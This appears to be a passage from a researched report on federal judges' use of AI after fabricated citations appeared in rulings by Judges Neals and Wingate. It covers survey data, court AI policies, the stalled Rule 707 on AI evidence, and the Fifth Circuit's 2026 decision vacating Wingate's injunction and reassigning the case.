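| How often the judge used any listed AI tool at work | Share of 112 judges |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

The 60 percent figure covers 69 people, a third of whom said they used AI rarely. It also includes the use of AI features in legal databases, which judges used more than general chatbots. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reported that the most popular tool was Westlaw's AI research service, at 38 percent, followed by ChatGPT at about 29 percent. Legal research was the main use for both judges (30 percent) and others in their chambers (39.8 percent). Fewer than 5 percent of judges used AI to draft and edit documents. The intern in Neals' chambers therefore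 used AI for its most common purpose, but few judges report using it themselves for the drafting help that Wingate described.

With 112 replies, chance alone could move the 60 percent figure by about nine points either way. A bigger problem is that more than three-quarters of the sampled judges did not answer, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI or worried about it. Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge this, and they treat the six replies from appeals judges as anecdotal. The timing may also have mattered, because Grassley had just publicly criticized two judges over AI, which would give others a reason to play down their own use. Rodriguez, the judge who ran the drafting experiment, co-wrote the paper, although his Northwestern colleagues gave him only anonymized answers.

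The answers about policy bear most directly on the two rulings. One judge in three permitted or encouraged AI in chambers, 20.4 percent formally prohibited it, as Neals does, and 17.6 percent discouraged it without a formal ban. About one in four had no official policy, months after the interim guidance went out. Court administrators had not offered any AI training, according to 45.5 percent of the judges, and 15.7 percent were not sure. Where administrators did offer it, three judges in four attended, so reluctance does not seem to be the main obstacle to training.

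### Rules for chambers in 2026

Judges kept experimenting with AI while they waited for permanent rules. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) described federal judges trying generative AI on jury instructions, questions for hearings and procedural histories. Wingate had said his clerk used Perplexity for a task similar to drafting procedural histories. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that came up.

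No single national policy governed the courts' use of AI. Rodriguez said in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy. Wingate had not mentioned a policy for judges in his district.

AI misuse was among the leading topics when the judiciary's leaders met in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. After a meeting of the Judicial Conference that month, Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who heads the task force, told reporters that its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues, from information security and ethics training to probation and public defenders' work. They had made 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance for judges. InternetUA reported that the task force expected to present more within the next year, and that the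 matter would then go to the Judicial Conference.

The thirty recommendations were some progress, but the courts had still not published the guidance for judges, and on that schedule the interim version could be two years old before anything replaces it. This falls well short of the quick and decisive action Grassley had asked for. Neals tied his ban to the arrival of permanent rules, so it should still be in force.

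Thomas was still fairly optimistic about AI, and his examples were of clerical work. The Ninth Circuit has used it to turn handwritten filings into readable text. The Ninth, Fifth and Sixth Circuits use it to check tens of thousands of filings against their formatting and procedural rules. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, explained that the software flags defective documents so that the clerk's office can ask for corrected ones, and does not decide whether to reject an appeal. Success at these checks is little evidence that AI can draft opinions reliably, since an error in a draft opinion can misstate the law, while an error in a filing check only makes someone file again.

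### The separate rules on evidence

The courts' most visible AI project in this period concerns evidence, meaning what the parties may show a judge or jury. It does not cover how chambers write opinions, so it would not have affected either ruling. The two are easy to confuse because Conrad had described both the evidence project and the courts' work on AI use in chambers in the same letter.

One proposal, Rule 707, would apply when a party offers the output of an AI system, such as a facial recognition match, without an expert witness. The party would have to show that the output meets the reliability standard for expert testimony. The courts published a draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Justice Department argued that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover AI evidence, as Law360's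 *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported.

On May 7, 2026, the advisory committee on evidence rules chose not to move ahead with its draft rule. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explained that the committee had revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert, and wanted technology specialists to examine it in the fall. The committee is also holding in reserve a second rule on deepfakes, fabricated recordings or images that pass for real ones. It saw little urgency because only 15 judges in a survey said they had dealt with the issue. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) put the number surveyed at 931 and reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts.

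Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI rulemaking, amid disputes over the burden on litigators and how to define AI. Those disputes concern rules for parties and their lawyers, and do not explain the delay in permanent guidance for judges and their staff, who need no new rule of evidence to check a citation.

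### The change of Senate control

Grassley will soon have less power to carry out his warning. Democrats won control of the Senate in the November 2026 elections, so he will lose the committee chair in January. He can still write to judges, but he will no longer decide which hearings the committee holds or which bills it takes up. Meanwhile, on November 10 he set aside several of the committee's usual practices to speed votes on President Trump's judicial nominees, according to a HuffPost report quoted in Political Wire's *Grassley Rushes Through Trump Judicial Nominees* (2026).

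The Democrats have not commented on the judges' replies, so it is unclear whether the next chair will care about AI in chambers. The firmest response to either judge so far came in October 2026, when the Fifth Circuit removed Wingate from the Mississippi case.

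## What later happened in the two lawsuits, to October 2026

The Fifth Circuit could review Wingate's ruling because he had granted an injunction. Federal appeals courts normally wait until a trial court has finished with a case, but a party can immediately appeal an order that grants or refuses an injunction. There is no similar exception for an order refusing to dismiss a lawsuit, so CorMedix had no automatic right to appeal when Neals ruled against it.

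### CorMedix after the replacement opinion

Neals' August 19, 2025 opinion allowed the investors' suit to go ahead. The next stage was discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and make witnesses available for questioning. A 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, generally pauses discovery in such suits until the judge rules on a motion to dismiss. The ruling mattered to CorMedix, even though Neals had not decided who was right, because discovery is expensive and defendants often settle to avoid it.

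CorMedix could have asked Neals to reconsider or sought an early appeal, which requires permission from both the trial judge and the appeals court. It is unclear whether the company tried either, or whether the parties have since settled. Investor suits that survive a motion to dismiss usually settle, so there is a good chance that no higher court will examine how Neals handled the June opinion.

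### The injunction built on the faulty order

On August 1, 2025, Wingate refused to explain the errors in his restraining order and extended it by 14 days. He heard evidence on August 5 and 6 and granted the preliminary injunction on August 18. The state appealed the injunction but not the restraining order.

Wingate's injunction, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order* (2025), blocked four provisions of House Bill 1193: a ban on programs, courses and offices that promote DEI, a ban on engaging in a list of "divisive concepts", and two overlapping bans on requiring diversity training. The rest of the law stayed in force, including its ban on preferential treatment by race or sex, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi's Ban on Diversity Programs in Public Schools Will Remain Blocked*.

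Wingate had better evidence by then. James Thomas, a sociology professor at the University of Mississippi, testified that even *Of Mice and Men* might count as divisive. Amy Coronado, a doctoral student, feared that the law would end her group for women in science. The third witness was Cliff Johnson, a law professor whose written declaration Wingate had attributed to someone else in July. The state called no witnesses. Wingate could probably have written an injunction without relying on the July order.

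In granting the injunction, Wingate wrote that the court "generally incorporates by reference its discussion and analysis in its TRO" (temporary restraining order). He mentioned that he had "revised and corrected" that order, but not what had been wrong with it. He also seems to have cited it under two docket numbers, 51 and 53, which makes it hard to tell whether he always meant the corrected version. Even the corrected version cited *Cousins*, the nonexistent Fourth Circuit case, so that citation became part of the background to an injunction that lasted 14 months.

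The injunction also has smaller citation errors. Wingate dated *Jackson Women's Health Organization v. Currier*, a 2014 Fifth Circuit decision, to 1998. He also gave the wrong volume number for *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a leading Supreme Court case on teachers' speech. Both cases are real, and these are ordinary clerical errors, but they suggest that nobody was checking citations very carefully, even weeks after lawyers and reporters had exposed the July errors.

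### Why the Fifth Circuit threw the injunction out

An appeals court ordinarily leaves a ruling in place if the judge's mistakes made no difference to the outcome. At oral argument, a Fifth Circuit judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. It was hard to be confident of that because Wingate had adopted the restraining order's entire analysis.

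On October 22, 2026, the three-judge panel vacated (canceled) the injunction and told the chief judge of the Southern District of Mississippi to give the case to another judge "for all further proceedings". Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. Judge Catharina Haynes agreed with the outcome but did not join the reasoning, so the decision to replace Wingate was unanimous, but the harsh language about him comes from only two judges.

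Smith began with the fabrications. He called the proceedings before Wingate "a botch job, to say the least" and wrote that the judge had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications", as Arrington quoted him. Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* reported that the panel removed Wingate for "extraordinarily grave errors". *Cousins* weakened Wingate's position further because it was still in the corrected order more than a year after Mississippi Today questioned it.

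The majority also objected to how Wingate handled the docket, including the unexplained replacement, which it called backdated, and his refusal to restore the original. In a footnote, Smith called the court "lucky" to have the July 20 text, which was still on the docket only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to their motion. Without it, the panel would have had to rely on other people's descriptions of the order.

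Robinson reported that the majority relied on Wingate's letter to Grassley to explain how the errors arose. Christina Frohock had expected that only an appeals court could get an explanation from Wingate, but Grassley obtained one and the appeals court used it. The panel seems to have accepted Wingate's account as given, which leaves open whether he read the July order before issuing it. Some judges may now say less when Congress sends them similar requests, because they know a voluntary answer may appear in an opinion removing them from a case.

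### The disputed Supreme Court precedents

The majority's third complaint was that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. The majority probably meant one or more of the decisions most important to the injunction, and his treatment of three of them is open to criticism.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerns facial challenges, in which plaintiffs attack a law as a whole rather than its use against particular people. A court must work out the law's full range of applications and weigh the unconstitutional ones against the rest. The state argued that the plaintiffs had not met this standard. Wingate replied that they had identified many books, subjects and student groups at risk, but this addressed only the potentially unconstitutional applications. For the constitutional ones, he relied on the state's failure to offer enough examples, although he accepted that the state did not carry the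 burden of proof.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions to what is needed to give complete relief to plaintiffs with standing to sue. Wingate blocked the four provisions statewide. He had one good argument for this, that a school cannot easily run one set of courses and rules for the teachers who sued and another for everyone else. But he also relied on proposed classes of Mississippi's public school teachers, students and parents without certifying them, the formal step that lets a few plaintiffs represent a larger group. He added that injunctions of this kind should be "all-or-nothing renditions", which is hard to reconcile with *CASA*.

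The third decision, *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, but left open whether this applies to teaching and scholarship. The state acknowledged that the question was unsettled, and Wingate wrote that this admission alone "preaches that an injunction should issue". This reverses the burden, because plaintiffs seeking an injunction must show that they are likely to win, and an open legal question makes that harder.

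Appeals courts often correct legal mistakes like these and usually return the case to the same judge. Wingate would probably not have been removed from the case for these mistakes alone.

### The test for taking a case from a judge

The Fifth Circuit calls reassignment an extraordinary power that it rarely uses. In earlier decisions, including *In re DaimlerChrysler* (2002), it described two tests. The stricter one has three parts:

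- Would the judge have substantial difficulty putting aside views or findings that the appeals court has rejected?
- Would a new judge help preserve the appearance of justice?
- Would the change cause waste and duplication out of proportion to the gain in apparent fairness?

The more lenient test is whether the judge's conduct might reasonably lead an objective observer to question his impartiality. Arrington reported that the panel applied both tests and found that each was met.

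The facts fit the tests fairly well. Wingate had defended the July order as needing only clerical corrections and then adopted its analysis in the injunction, so one could doubt that he would start afresh. Reassigning the case would also waste relatively little work, since when Wingate granted the injunction he had held a two-day hearing with three witnesses and discovery was still on hold. His conduct after the errors came out is stronger evidence on the appearance of justice than the errors themselves. A judge can publish a bad draft without favoring either side, but if he then removes it from public view and refuses to explain, observers will wonder whether he is impartial.

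Smith went further and suggested bias, writing that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". The known evidence for this is weak. The invented facts helped the plaintiffs, but a chatbot helping to draft an order in their favor would probably produce material that supports it. In Neals' case, too, the misreported decisions all supported his ruling, and nobody has publicly accused him of having an agenda. Wingate has also not said that anyone used AI on the August injunction. The accusation was unnecessary for reassignment, because the lenient test requires only a reasonable appearance of partiality.

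The order applies to this case alone, and Wingate keeps the rest of his docket. The panel imposed no sanction on him.

### What remains of the challenge to the law

The panel left the new judge to decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, and gave 10 pages of guidance on how to read the law and which precedents to apply.

That guidance may matter more to Mississippi's teachers than the criticism of Wingate. The court said the law does not apply to scholarly work, student groups or creative work, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026). The court also rejected fears, several of them raised by the plaintiffs' own witnesses, that the law would forbid discussion of Martin Luther King Jr., the Ku Klux Klan, Juneteenth or *Of Mice and Men*. The narrower reading gives teachers some reassurance, though Mississippi's state courts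 do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state law. It also weakens the teachers' lawsuit, because much of their argument was that nobody could tell what the law prohibited.

In a three-sentence concurrence, Haynes joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, which vacates the injunction, returns the case and orders the reassignment. She wrote that it was important on remand to make sure the law does not stop teachers from teaching students not to discriminate, as set out in Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. This suggests that her reservations were at least partly about the opinion's guidance on the challenged law. It is unclear whether she also thought the majority had been too hard on Wingate.

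McKenna Raney, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Mississippi who represents the plaintiffs, called it "heartening" that the court had exempted discussions that teachers have held for years. But she said the limits on what teachers may discuss were still "murky". Wingate's chambers and the attorney general's office did not immediately respond to reporters. Grassley is not known to have commented.

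Raney said that the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and that the blocked provisions would take effect seven days after the deadline passed or the court refused. Arrington wrote that the state could already enforce the law again, but Raney's account is more detailed and matches the usual procedure. The plaintiffs are not known to have filed a petition. The standard deadline in a case without a federal party is 14 days, so the provisions probably took effect in mid-November, unless the plaintiffs did file or the court extended the deadline.

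### Other remedies for a judge's AI errors

The quickest remedy is to tell the judge about the errors, which in both lawsuits led the judge to withdraw his ruling the next day. But a judge who corrects his own ruling also controls how much the public learns about what went wrong. An appeal puts the matter before other judges, but not every ruling can be appealed, and a case is usually reassigned to a new judge only if it reaches an appeals court.

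A lawsuit for damages against a judge will almost certainly fail. In August 2026 Gloria Navarro, a federal judge in Nevada, dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which a man sued a state judge, alleging that the judge had "relied wholly" on AI to decide his case. Judges have absolute immunity from such suits unless their conduct was not judicial or they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. The plaintiff argued that both exceptions applied because a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act. Navarro disagreed, because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the dispute concerned a case before that judge. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes for Reason, noted that under this decision the judge could not be sued even if the allegation was true.

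Neals and Wingate admitted far less than that, so the same reasoning would easily protect them. Courts have generally extended this immunity to law clerks too.

Anyone can also file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. The chief judge of the regional appeals court reviews it first, and can open one without an outside complaint. Complaints that merely dispute a ruling fail, so the false citations alone might not be enough. A complaint about the backdated order, or about a judge leaving his work to unsupervised staff, would have a better chance. But the chief judge can end the matter if the judge has already taken suitable corrective action, and the new rules in both chambers might qualify.

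It is unclear whether anyone has filed a complaint against Neals or Wingate. The process is largely confidential, so one could be pending without the public knowing. If a complaint succeeded, a council of judges could censure the judge, stop sending him new cases for a time or ask him to retire. Only Congress can remove an Article III judge from office, by impeachment.
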